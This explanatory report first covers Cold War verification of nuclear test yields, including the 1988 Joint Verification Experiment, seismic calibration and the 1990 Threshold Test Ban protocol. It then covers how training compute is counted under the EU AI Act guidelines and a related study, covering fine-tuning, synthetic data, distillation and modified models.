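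Sykes and Ekstrom's combined seismic estimate came within a few kilotons of the cable readings, which was partly luck. They put the uncertainty of that estimate at a factor of 1.62, or a range of about 70 to 183 kilotons, and their surface-wave data gave values as high as 145. The close match therefore does not show that seismology was accurate to a few percent.

The experiment does show that the correction for the hot mantle under Nevada was about right. If the true yield was 119 kilotons, close to the average of the two on-site values, an analyst who made no correction would have estimated about 330 kilotons. One who used half of the 0.35-unit correction, as the Air Force's review panel had advised in 1977, would have estimated about 200.

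A single explosion could not determine the correction exactly. The cable result could be wrong by a factor of 1.3, or 0.09 magnitude units, and the P-wave magnitude of one explosion at the site scatters by about as much at 95 percent confidence. If these two errors are independent, the experiment determined the correction to within about 0.13 units. That was precise enough to reject the half-size correction, which was 0.175 units too small, but not to reject a correction that differed from the experiment's value by 0.1 units.

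Neither government had officially released these yields when Sykes wrote in December 1991, and they seem to have stayed secret since. Since 1976 the United States has announced only ranges for most tests, such as 20 to 150 kilotons. In *Side-by-Side as Equals*, Eilers said only that the measurements agreed well and gave yields with "acceptable uncertainty". The press figures for Shagan, though also unofficial, are more convincing than those for Kearsarge because independent seismic estimates closely support them.

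### The older tests on a checked scale

In September 1989 the Soviet specialists Bocharov, Zelentsov and Mikhailov published in the journal *Atomnaya Energiya* data on 96 underground explosions at the Kazakh site between 1961 and 1972, including yields for some of them. The three largest yields they reported for Shagan River, from one test in 1969 and two in 1972, were 125, 140 and 165 kilotons.

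Outsiders had good reason to check these numbers, because if the Soviets had understated the yields of old tests, anyone who used those figures for calibration would also have underestimated later tests, including any above the treaty limit.

Sykes therefore compared the published yields with a magnitude formula that did not depend on them. After corrections for position within the site, the three largest explosions fell very close to the formula's line. Ringdal and Marshall's Lg formula is an even better check, because they published it in July 1989, two months before the Soviet article. The last column of the table shows the results of their formula for the two explosions in 1972. All yields are in kilotons.

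| Date | Soviet published yield | Sykes, P waves | Sykes, Lg waves | Sykes, average | Ringdal and Marshall, Lg waves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 November 1972 | 165 | 144 | 165 | 154 | 166 |
| 10 December 1972 | 140 | 125 | 153 | 138 | 165 |

The largest discrepancy is 18 percent. Van der Vink and Paine found that Lg readings from Norway for four of the published explosions fell within the factor of 1.3 that officials claimed for CORRTEX. Sykes's formula also worked for a much smaller test in February 1972, giving an estimate of 18 kilotons when the published yield was 16.

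The Shagan explosion strengthened these checks because Americans had measured its yield themselves. Sykes fitted one line to the three published explosions and to Shagan, with its yield set at 119 kilotons. The average of the P-wave and Lg magnitudes scattered around the line by only 0.018 units, equivalent to about 5 percent in yield. Four points are not many, but if Bocharov and colleagues had understated their yields by a fifth, Shagan would have stood clearly apart from the other three.

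With the scale confirmed, Sykes recalculated the yields of all the Shagan River tests. Only five tests between the start of the 150-kiloton limit in 1976 and mid-1988 had estimates above 150 kilotons: 157, 158, 162, 169 and 170. When he averaged the P-wave and Lg estimates, random error alone was typically a factor of 1.14, so a 150-kiloton test could easily appear to be as large as 171. He concluded that all the tests were consistent with Soviet compliance.

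The estimates were also consistent with small violations. Sykes wrote that they could not reliably reveal an excess of 10 percent or less. For example, the Soviets reported a yield of 165 kilotons for the explosion of 2 November 1972, 10 percent above the later limit, but the seismic average was 154. The tests most likely to have slightly exceeded the limit were those of 18 August 1979 and 27 October 1984, estimated at 169 and 170 kilotons. Sykes and colleagues had earlier estimated the 1984 test at 140 kilotons, so a change of method could still shift a single estimate by a fifth.

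Larger violations would have stood out. In July 1973, before the treaty, the Soviet Union fired a test at Shagan River that Sykes put at 193 kilotons, and there is high confidence that its yield exceeded 150. No test after 1976 was nearly as large.

The new yields also indicated that the Soviets had probably stayed well below the limit during its first three years. The Heritage Foundation's best argument had been that they would hardly have kept their tests to half the permitted yield until 1978. Sykes found that the Soviet Union tested nothing above 120 kilotons at Shagan River between July 1973 and June 1979, and that its largest tests after 1976 clustered around 138 kilotons. He noted that American tests showed a similar cluster slightly below 150 kilotons in the early 1980s.

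### The accusation fades and the data stay secret

By the end of September 1988, the US government had strong calibration data from the five yields it received in June and its own measurement of Shagan, but it did not withdraw the charge that the Soviet Union had probably broken the treaty. In February 1990, in its first annual report on Soviet compliance, the administration of George H. W. Bush stopped calling the tests "likely" violations and wrote instead that "past evidence suggested" that a number of them had exceeded the limit.

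Van der Vink and Paine point out that the new wording left open the possibility that American analysts had misread the evidence, but it did not settle the question. Without admitting an error, the administration dropped an accusation it could no longer easily defend. Anyone who wanted to know what the new data showed about the old tests had to rely on outside scientists such as Sykes.

Those scientists had to work from newspaper reports because the government refused to release the yields of Shagan and the five earlier Soviet tests. The Natural Resources Defense Council and a group of lawyers sued the Department of Energy for the data under the Freedom of Information Act. The council, an environmental group, ran seismic stations near the Kazakh site with the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

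The main dispute was over which side wanted the data kept secret. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council testified that Viktor Karpov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, had said that the Soviets offered to publish the data and the American delegation refused. A former American ambassador to the talks declared that the two sides had never agreed to release the data, but did not say which had objected. The Department of Energy dismissed the evidence of Soviet consent as hearsay. It also argued that the court could not make it reveal what it knew of the Soviet position, because that would disclose confidential diplomatic exchanges. The judge found that if Moscow had already communicated its consent, "nothing remains for the United States to negotiate". The court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union broke up, with the data still unreleased.

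This account comes mainly from the plaintiffs' side, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council. Still, the usual reason for secrecy was weak here, because the Soviets knew the yields of their own tests and the two countries had exchanged their data on Kearsarge in Geneva on 30 August 1988. A list of papers from the Nevada experiment, now at the National Archives, includes "Transfer of Data, plus 5 Diskettes" among the items the Americans gave the Soviets. Withholding the yields mainly kept them from independent seismologists, who could have used them to test the government's claims.

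### Technical problem or political obstacle

The experiment has a reputation as a technical solution to a diplomatic problem. In *Back to the Future*, Mayhew (2021) calls it a success. According to *Lab-to-Lab*, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' online history of cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories, comparing the methods allowed the two countries to agree on new verification rules, and the treaty was then ratified.

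Before the experiment, no American had used CORRTEX in Kazakh rock, and nobody had shown that a foreign crew could work beside a nuclear device without learning its secrets. The American and Soviet scientists also did not know whether their measurements and models of the same rock would agree. The experiment answered these questions well enough for negotiators to proceed, although engineers from both countries continued to work until 1990 on devices to keep classified signals out of the cables.

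The experiment was less necessary for measuring Soviet yields. Sykes and Ekstrom got 113 kilotons using existing formulas and types of waves that seismologists had used for years. The American government also had the yields of five earlier Soviet tests before either of the experiment's explosions. If it had believed those figures, it could have used them in July 1988 to recalculate the yield of every older test at Shagan River.

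But it had no particular reason to believe them, and this is the best argument for the experiment. A cheating country could have declared false yields, which would have made every estimate based on them wrong. A yield measured by American scientists makes this deception much harder, because false yields would not fit the same line as the measured one. The experiment therefore improved the evidence, mainly by testing whether the Soviets had reported their yields honestly.

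The American government did not treat the experiment as an open contest between methods. On the day of the Shagan explosion, before anyone could have fully analysed the data, the White House announced that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and "should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use". The Reagan Library statement also called CORRTEX "our preferred method". According to Lamb, the United States had chosen not to record seismic waves near the Kazakh site because it was strongly committed to hydrodynamic methods. The unexpectedly high readings from Kearsarge did not change its position.

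Van der Vink and Paine go further and argue that officials promoted CORRTEX to delay a complete test ban. They quote Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post and wrote in September 1988 that some people in the government saw the method's limits as virtues, because time spent on it made a complete ban easier to resist. Gaffney opposed a test ban himself, so he was not trying to discredit its opponents. But his remark describes only some officials' motives, and the Soviets had their own reasons for cooperating. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that Moscow had not wanted to offend Washington while they were negotiating cuts in missiles and conventional forces.

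On the whole, the political reading explains more of the dispute over past tests. The experiment confirmed a bias correction that seismologists had already worked out, and it made the old accusation hard to repeat. But it did not persuade the American government to rely on seismology alone, since the White House used the result to argue for cables at future tests.

In the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, Mikhailov, who later became Russia's minister of atomic energy, says the main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists, not the measurements. He once told Eilers that he had sat on a committee that chose American cities as targets, and that it made a big difference now that he could put faces to them.

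## The 1990 verification rules

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a new protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 1 June 1990. The 1974 protocol had relied on declared geology and a few declared yields. The new one let each country take its own measurements at the other's test site. It allowed both the cables the Americans had wanted and the seismometers the Soviets had wanted.

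The 1990 protocol also defined a test, which the treaty had not. A test is either a single explosion or several explosions within a tenth of a second and a circle two kilometres across, and the yields of all the explosions are added together. Two 100-kiloton devices fired together within such a circle count as one test of 200 kilotons, which breaks the limit.

### Rights that depend on the planned yield

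The other country may do more to verify a test when the planned yield is larger. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the thresholds are 35 kilotons for on-site inspection and 50 kilotons for both kinds of yield measurement.

| Planned yield | What the other country may do |
| --- | --- |
| 35 kilotons or less | Monitor from outside only, except under the yearly minimum |
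| Above 35 and up to 50 kilotons | Inspect the site to check the declared rock and the conditions of the test |
| Above 50 kilotons | Measure the yield with a cable near the device and record at seismic stations inside the testing country |

For a test above 50 kilotons, a country that chooses not to use the cable method may carry out an inspection instead. The right to seismic measurement covers three named stations in each country. The Soviet stations are at Obninsk, Arti and Novosibirsk.

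Each country tells the other how many tests above the triggers it plans for the coming calendar year. At least 200 days before each such test, it gives the planned date, the location, the depth of the hole, the type of rock and the depth of the water table. It also states whether the planned yield is above 35 or 50 kilotons. The other country then has 20 days to say which of its rights it will use.

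The protocol sets a yearly minimum for cable measurements because a country could otherwise avoid them for years by testing only small devices. During the first five years, if a country conducts fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in a year, the other may use the cable on up to two of the first country's largest tests. After that, the minimum is one test a year. The minimum doesn't guarantee good data, because the cable method is less accurate at low yields.

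### Conditions for a usable measurement

The American method assumes a spherical shock wave, but the layout of a test can easily make the wave non-spherical. Van der Vink and Paine cite calculations in which placing the device at one end of a long canister changes the apparent yield by a factor of three or four, which could hide a serious violation.

The protocol describes a standard configuration. It limits the size of the canister and the hole, specifies how densely the crew must fill the space around the canister, and restricts the pipes that could carry energy towards the cable. The visitors may check these conditions as the crew installs the device.

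The protocol allows weapon experiments that cannot fit the standard configuration, and provides for them a reference test, a standard explosion that the visitors also measure. Comparing the two records is again a form of calibration, this time for the shock wave. The host must carry out a second suitable explosion, which gives designers a reason to keep to the standard layout where they can.

Other rules protect weapon secrets. Visitors may not look inside the canister or use instruments to learn what it contains. They bring two identical sets of recording equipment, and the host chooses which one they use and can examine the other. The visitors cannot know which set the host will open, so hiding an extra sensor in either is risky. The host also takes any photographs the visitors are entitled to, and devices in the cable line block signals that could reveal how the weapon performed.

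The protocol is much less specific about how to resolve a disagreement over the yield. It does not prescribe a formula for converting the records into kilotons or appoint a neutral judge. For each test, a coordinating group of experts from both countries settles practical matters such as the schedule. Questions about compliance go to a Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two governments can discuss them but neither can outvote the other.

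A reading slightly above 150 kilotons would therefore lead to a discussion between the two governments, in which their earlier understanding on slight, unintended breaches would also matter. Outsiders would probably learn little about the discussion, because neither government can release measurement results without the other's consent.

### A 120-kiloton test from notice to estimate

Suppose the Soviet Union plans a 120-kiloton test at Shagan River and announces 200 days ahead that the yield will exceed 50 kilotons. Within 20 days, the United States replies that it will use a cable and the three seismic stations. The coordinating group agrees on a schedule, and the Americans ship their equipment for examination.

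At the site, the Americans take rock samples, survey the two holes and lower their cable into the satellite hole. They watch the canister go down and check the material that fills the hole above it.

The Los Alamos formula puts the shock front of a 120-kiloton test 14.5 metres from the device one millisecond after the explosion. If the cable record shows the front at that distance, the estimate is about 120 kilotons, and if it shows the front 30 centimetres further out, the estimate rises to about 133. Analysts use many such readings, which reduces the effect of random timing errors but not of an error in the survey.

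With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, 95 percent of cable estimates for this test would fall between 92 and 156 kilotons, and about one in 20 would be above the legal limit. If the second estimate, from the seismic stations, has the same uncertainty factor and independent errors, the average of the two has a factor of about 1.2, and the range narrows to between 100 and 144 kilotons. The analysts could then be fairly confident that the test was legal. They would have less reason for confidence if they had calibrated the seismic estimate with earlier cable readings that had the same error.

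### Why the triggers are so far below the limit

All these rights depend on the yield that the testing country declares. If it plans a 180-kiloton test but declares 30 kilotons, it does not have to give the other side advance notice of that test or allow a cable to be installed, and the cable cannot be added after the test.

A low trigger makes this lie harder to hide. Suppose the right to use a cable applied only to tests declared above 140 kilotons. A country could declare 140, fire 180 and rely on the uncertainty of outside seismic estimates. Even with a calibrated site and an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a lawful 140-kiloton test could plausibly give a reading as high as 182. A 180-kiloton test would give a reading below 182 more than half the time.

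With a trigger of 50 kilotons, the country would have to declare a 180-kiloton test as 50 kilotons or less. A lawful test of that size should rarely give a calibrated reading above 65 kilotons. If the errors are random and the calibration is right for that part of the site, a 180-kiloton explosion has practically no chance of giving a reading of 65 or less.

Calibration matters a great deal here because, with the old factor-of-two uncertainty, a 50-kiloton test could plausibly read as high as 100 kilotons, and a 150-kiloton test would read below 100 about one time in eight. Seismic monitoring from outside provides a second estimate of the declared large tests and also covers tests that a country declares as small or doesn't declare at all. The cable measurements can improve the seismic estimates by supplying known yields.

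Both countries already had such monitoring. According to *Teleseismic Monitoring of Underground Nuclear Explosions at the Nevada Test Site*, the Soviet station at Borovoye began continuous observation of the Nevada site in 1960 and had recorded digitally since 1965. Analysts could therefore use a Soviet cable measurement in Nevada to reinterpret decades of earlier records, as the Americans had done with the Shagan measurement.

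The 50-kiloton trigger also had a technical basis. Van der Vink and Paine report that the Reagan administration's forecast that the cable method would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites applied only above 50 kilotons and only in rock types American testers already knew. The forecast rested on four experiments in Nevada with a cable in a satellite hole. Officials often left out the rock condition when they publicly compared the method with seismology. An inspection at 35 kilotons avoids part of the problem, because knowing the rock and the water table improves a seismic estimate even without a cable.

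### Ratification and two tests in Nevada

The US Senate consented unanimously to ratification on 25 September 1990, after its leaders had agreed that nobody would offer amendments. The treaty entered into force on 11 December. The Senate's resolution supported both continued weapon testing and negotiations towards a complete ban, a combination that van der Vink and Paine call paradoxical. The Bush administration told the senators that it would need an unspecified period of experience with the new rules before it could consider further limits.

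The Soviet Union conducted its last test on Novaya Zemlya on 24 October, about seven weeks before the rules took effect. In June 1991 it announced two more tests in Kazakhstan for later that year, and the United States said it would send inspectors. But Kazakhstan closed the test site in August, and Gorbachev declared a one-year moratorium in October. The United States never used its treaty right to place cables beside Soviet explosions, which it had spent years demanding.

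Soviet teams did use their right to monitor American tests. The United States declared two tests for 1991 large enough to be open to verification. In February, experts from both countries began planning the first Soviet visit. The Americans had to inspect tons of cable, metal tubing and recording equipment for the visit before it went to Nevada. The American hosts came from the On-Site Inspection Agency, a Pentagon body created in 1988 for a missile treaty. According to Willford's *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (1997), teams from the former Soviet Union monitored two American tests on site, one in 1991 and one in 1992.

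The 1991 test was probably Hoya, fired that September with an announced yield of 20 to 150 kilotons. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Weapons Test Shakes Las Vegas* reported that Soviet scientists monitored the preparations for several weeks but were not present for the explosion, which bad weather had delayed. They may have inspected the site without measuring the yield, so Hoya is weak evidence that the Soviet cable method worked under the new rules.

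*Operation JULIN*, a Los Alamos account of the last American test series, describes Junction, fired on 26 March 1992, as a treaty verification test, but gives its yield only as between 20 and 150 kilotons. Lubbock, another test in the series, had the same announced range but was not a verification test. The range is so wide that the public cannot tell which tests were above the triggers of 35 and 50 kilotons.

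The last American test was on 23 September 1992. Congress gave final approval to a moratorium the next day, and President Bill Clinton later extended it. Willford noted in 1997 that the treaty and its protocol remained in effect in case testing resumed. Two monitored tests showed that foreign teams could work in Nevada under the rules, but they were too few to show how the two governments would have handled a reading of 170 kilotons, or whether they would have kept declaring yields honestly over many years.

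### Did the rules delay a complete ban?

Van der Vink and Paine think they did, and that this was the intention. They cite Frank Gaffney's remark that some officials welcomed the limits of CORRTEX. They also cite an October 1988 *Scientific American* report that White House officials had privately acknowledged hoping to reduce the momentum of test-ban supporters by creating an appearance of progress.

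They also describe how the government treated seismic data. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union, and Moscow seemed willing, but the White House rejected the plan. That year Robert Barker, who led the American side in the testing talks, complained that seismologists had "no hard data" for their estimates of Soviet yields. In June 1988 the administration told a House committee that seismic stations on Soviet territory "would serve no practical purpose" for comparison with CORRTEX, but again complained of inadequate data. If the government had wanted the most accurate yield estimates, it would have had good reason to accept the stations.

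Another of their examples is less convincing. In 1979 the United States proposed a seismic station at Obninsk, then withdrew the offer after the Soviets had accepted it. But President Jimmy Carter was seeking a complete ban at the time, and the stated reason for the withdrawal was the technology export controls that followed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

The negotiators had a practical reason for the detailed rules. The Senate had twice failed to complete ratification, and some senators had said they lacked confidence in the measurement of Soviet tests. No senator voted against the treaty with the new protocol. The Reagan and Bush administrations argued openly that this treaty had to come before any further restriction.

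The critics reply that calibrated seismic stations inside the Soviet Union would have been about as accurate and much less intrusive, and the technical evidence supports them. But the protocol did give each country access to seismic stations inside the other, which was part of what the critics wanted. Van der Vink and Paine themselves call the acceptance of intrusive verification a precedent for monitoring a worldwide ban.

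The charge of delay is harder to establish than that of obstruction. The Soviet Union stopped testing for 19 months from August 1985 and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined, but Reagan declined. His administration wanted to keep testing regardless of what seismometers could measure, so a simpler protocol would probably not have produced a complete ban under Reagan or Bush. The verification dispute gave both presidents a respectable reason to wait, and it kept Congress and the negotiators occupied with explosions near 150 kilotons, which a complete ban would have prohibited anyway.

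## What counts as the training compute of one model

A limit on training compute needs a rule for which computation to count, much as the 1990 protocol needed one for explosions fired close together. A developer may train a model for months, restart training after failures, tune the model on text generated by another model, and pass it to a second company that trains it further. Two people who know every detail of this history can get totals that differ by a factor of several hundred, depending on what they include.

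Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers detailed rules for estimating training compute. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes somewhat different rules.

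### Two estimates of the same run

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the chips first run each token forward through the model to produce a prediction, then work backwards from the error to find out how to adjust each parameter. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and the backward pass about four. The total C is therefore roughly

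C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 open-weight model (one that anyone can download), has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues compare this with a more detailed calculation that includes the extra computation long passages of text require. That calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the simple formula is close in this case.

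The other estimate starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent utilisation, they would take about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Utilisation for language models is typically between 20 and 60 percent, so if the run lasted 68 days, an outsider's estimate could range from 1.9 × 10²⁵ to 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

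The two formulas can disagree by much more than this, as one of the Commission's examples suggests. In that example, an unnamed language model with one billion parameters took 370,000 hours of H100 time to train, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP by assuming 50 percent utilisation. The parameter formula would give the same total only if the model had processed about 110 trillion tokens. The largest data set in the other examples is 36 trillion tokens, which would give only 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Either utilisation was far below 50 percent, or the chips also did work that the parameter formula leaves out, such as running a larger model to guide the small one.

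Such large gaps seem to be unusual. For 23 models whose developers had published enough detail for both estimates, Erben and colleagues found an average difference of a factor of 1.4. They propose that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which in the average case is within a factor of 1.18 of each. (Their annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, but this hardly changes the result.)

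But part of the difference is systematic, because chip records can include side jobs and repeated work that the parameter formula omits. If a rule excludes that work, the parameter estimate may be right and the average of the two estimates too high.

The Commission lets developers choose any method, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent and they document their assumptions and uncertainties. A reported total of 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore stand for anything from 0.7 to 1.3 × 10²⁵, and a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ could have crossed the threshold. The upper end of the margin equals the factor of 1.3 that American officials wanted for Soviet yields. But the Commission attaches no probability to its margin, and the developer measures its own run with full access to the records.

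### Where honest counts differ

Some of the disagreement comes from recomputation. The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass needs. To save memory, developers often discard them and recalculate them. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, each token takes eight operations per parameter instead of six. A run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP then executes about 1.33 × 10²⁵.

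The Commission says developers need not count recomputation. The result of the hardware formula therefore depends on whether the developer's utilisation figure includes it. If a chip runs at 40 percent of its peak speed but spends a quarter of its operations on recomputation, only 30 percent of the peak goes towards the training work that counts. A developer who uses 40 percent has followed the formula but included work that the rules allow it to leave out.

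Halving the number of bits used to store each number typically doubles the operations a chip can perform per second. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. Erben and colleagues support this rule because, for the same total FLOP, a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic is only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit. But someone who estimates the total from the chips' peak speed will underestimate it by half if they assume 16-bit arithmetic when the developer used 8-bit. When a run mixes formats on the same chips and the records don't show how much computation used each, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak speed of the smallest format, which may overestimate the total.

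Erben and colleagues are less consistent about models that use extremely low precision. BitNet is an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with simple binary steps. They suggest that the 6 in the parameter formula might fall to 0.16 for such a model, which would turn a run of 10²⁵ FLOP into one of about 2.7 × 10²³. They get 0.16 by dividing 6 by the energy saving. This reflects how much energy the operations use rather than how many there are, which conflicts with the rule that all operations count equally. California's law avoids part of the problem by counting "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't get below its threshold just by switching to whole-number arithmetic.

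Sparse models use only some of their parameters for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the most common kind, the software sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the active parameters, which is well below the EU threshold, and 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with all the parameters, which is more than five times the threshold. The smaller figure is correct because the chips never perform the extra operations counted in the larger one. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers that formula only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

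In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, and a run that stops has to restart from its last saved copy. Even so, Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that hardware failures reduced utilisation in Llama 3's training by only about 1 percent.

Abandoned runs can be much larger. If a company trains five versions of a model with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and releases the best, it has used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in all. Erben and colleagues would count only the released version, because the others contributed nothing to its parameters. The Commission similarly leaves out experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them. There is a good reason to exclude such work, since otherwise a laboratory's whole research history would count towards its next model. But training five versions and choosing the best also uses more computation to get a better model, and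 the count omits the other four runs.

### Earlier and separate computation

The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. To decide whether a model has crossed the systemic-risk threshold, developers should, as a general rule, count all computation that contributed to its capabilities. For models without systemic risk, they should count only computation that directly contributes to changes in the parameters. Erben and colleagues use one definition for all models, which counts computation if it changes the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state.

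The difference matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the training software adjusts its parameters to favour the more successful ones. Much of the computation can go into the attempts. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and only about 10¹¹ to learn from it. Counting only the parameter changes would leave out more than 99 percent of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count all of it, because the moves were useful mainly for training that program at that stage.

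Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, counts under both sets of rules, though it has often been a small part of the total. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 1 percent as much computation as the original training. For Tülu 405B, a model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama, a later stage using pairs of better and worse answers took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly 1/80,000 of the original training. The share can be much larger in newer models that are trained to reason at length. Erben and colleagues put it at about a fifth for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025.

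The table compares how the two sets of rules treat other kinds of computation.

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including discarded samples | Does not count if other models could reuse the data |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Need not count | Does not count |
| Training a larger model that teaches this one | Need not count | Does not count |
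| Training the models merged into this one | Counts | Counts, with any shared base counted once |
| Testing the finished model for dangerous abilities | Need not count | Does not count |

Synthetic data is training material produced by another model, or by an earlier version of the same one. Erben and colleagues would treat it like text written by people and leave out the compute used to generate it, because a developer can reuse the data for many models and an auditor may be unable to tell where it came from. But a recital of the AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Commission follows the recital when the data is private, so a developer that generates 100 such samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to produce all 100.

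The exemption for public data creates a loophole, because a developer can use 10²⁵ FLOP to generate a data set, publish it, and then train on it without counting that compute. The drawback for the developer is that competitors can use the data too. The Commission exempts public data because public synthetic data may look just like any other public data. A developer who buys private synthetic data must count the compute used to generate it, but the seller may not disclose the amount.

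A developer can also combine the parameters of several models, for instance by averaging them. Suppose two companies start from the same base model, which took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and each trains its copy with another 3 × 10²⁴. Counting the base once gives the merged model a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding the two models' full totals gives 1.6 × 10²⁵, which is more computation than the companies performed because it counts the base twice.

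Erben and colleagues make an exception for a mixture-of-experts model built from existing models, where they would count only the largest of these. A model built from ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each would count as 10²⁵ FLOP, rather than 10²⁶. They argue that combining models adds less capability than the sum suggests, but admit that a developer could use the rule to hide computation. The Commission's rule includes the computation behind any existing weights that a developer integrates. This is safer for a legal limit because a developer can't reduce the total by splitting a run into several starting models.

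Neither formula depends on where the computation happens. If one company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at one site and a partner continues with 6 × 10²⁴ at another, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵. It is harder to determine who has to report it. Under the AI Act, the responsible company is the "provider", which develops a model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. When a consortium develops a model, the Commission expects the provider usually to be the coordinator, though it could be the consortium itself. California's law applies to whoever "trained or initiated the training" of a covered model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. This wording could cover both a company that orders a run and the contractor that carries it out.

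### A small model with a large teacher

In distillation, a developer uses a large model, the teacher, to train a smaller one, the student. The student can imitate the teacher's text or the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Either way, it acquires some of the teacher's abilities with much less computation.

Suppose a developer uses a teacher model to generate 5 trillion tokens of text, then trains a student model with 8 billion parameters on that text. The teacher took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and uses 500 billion parameters per token. Training the student takes 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 5 × 10¹², or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter the teacher uses, so generating the text takes another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the teacher generates three versions of everything and the developer keeps only one, generating the text takes 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

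| What counts towards the student | Total FLOP | Compared with the thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own training | 2.4 × 10²³ | Below 10²⁵ |
| Also the teacher's work on the text used | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | Below 10²⁵ |
| Also the text thrown away | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁵, below 10²⁶ |
| Also the teacher's own training | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |

Under the Commission's rules, the student's total is 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the text stays private, so a fairly small model is presumed to pose a systemic risk. If the developer publishes the text, the total falls to 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, although the student is equally capable. Erben and colleagues would use the lower figure whether or not the text is published, because other models could learn from the same text. But they would add the compute used to produce the teacher's probabilities if the student learned from those during training.

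New York's original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model as well as frontier models themselves, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It would have covered the student in the example because its teacher was a frontier model, without anyone having to add up the student's computation. Legislators have since removed that provision, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports.

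The argument for including the teacher's training compute is that the student could not have become so capable without it, but nobody knows how to calculate what share of that compute benefits the student. If all of it counts, a hundred students of one teacher each count as 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, including those that learned very little. A developer who uses another company's closed model as the teacher may not know how much compute its training took. If none of it counts, a threshold can miss very capable small models. The Commission can partly remedy this by classifying a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, even when its training compute is below the threshold.

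### When a second developer modifies the model

Further training adds to a model's total compute. The Commission doesn't want every company that fine-tunes a model to become its provider, so under its guideline a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

A third of Llama 3.1 405B's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is about 1.3 × 10²⁵. If the second company cannot be expected to know the original total and cannot estimate it, the limit is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that threshold is 10²⁵, so the limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A company that knows Llama's total could therefore do almost four times as much further training before becoming responsible as one that neither knows the total nor can estimate it.

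The new provider's documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification. But if the original model posed a systemic risk, the modified one does too, and its provider must notify the Commission, assess the risks and reduce them. The Commission said in 2025 that few modifications met the one-third criterion, which it described as primarily forward-looking.

The rule works poorly when the original total is just below the threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total is above 10²⁵. But the first company never crossed the threshold, and the second added less than a third of the original computation, so under the one-third test alone, neither is responsible for a model with systemic risk. A similar problem arises when several developers modify a model in turn. If three companies each add 30 percent to the running total, the final model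 has used about 2.2 times the original computation, though none of them reached a third. The criterion is only indicative, so officials could decide such cases differently.

Much smaller modifications can also change what a model can do. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45 to 68 percent after extra training that used about 2 percent of the original computation. One test of a small model is weak evidence about dangerous abilities in large ones, but it shows that one-third is not a natural boundary between minor and significant changes.

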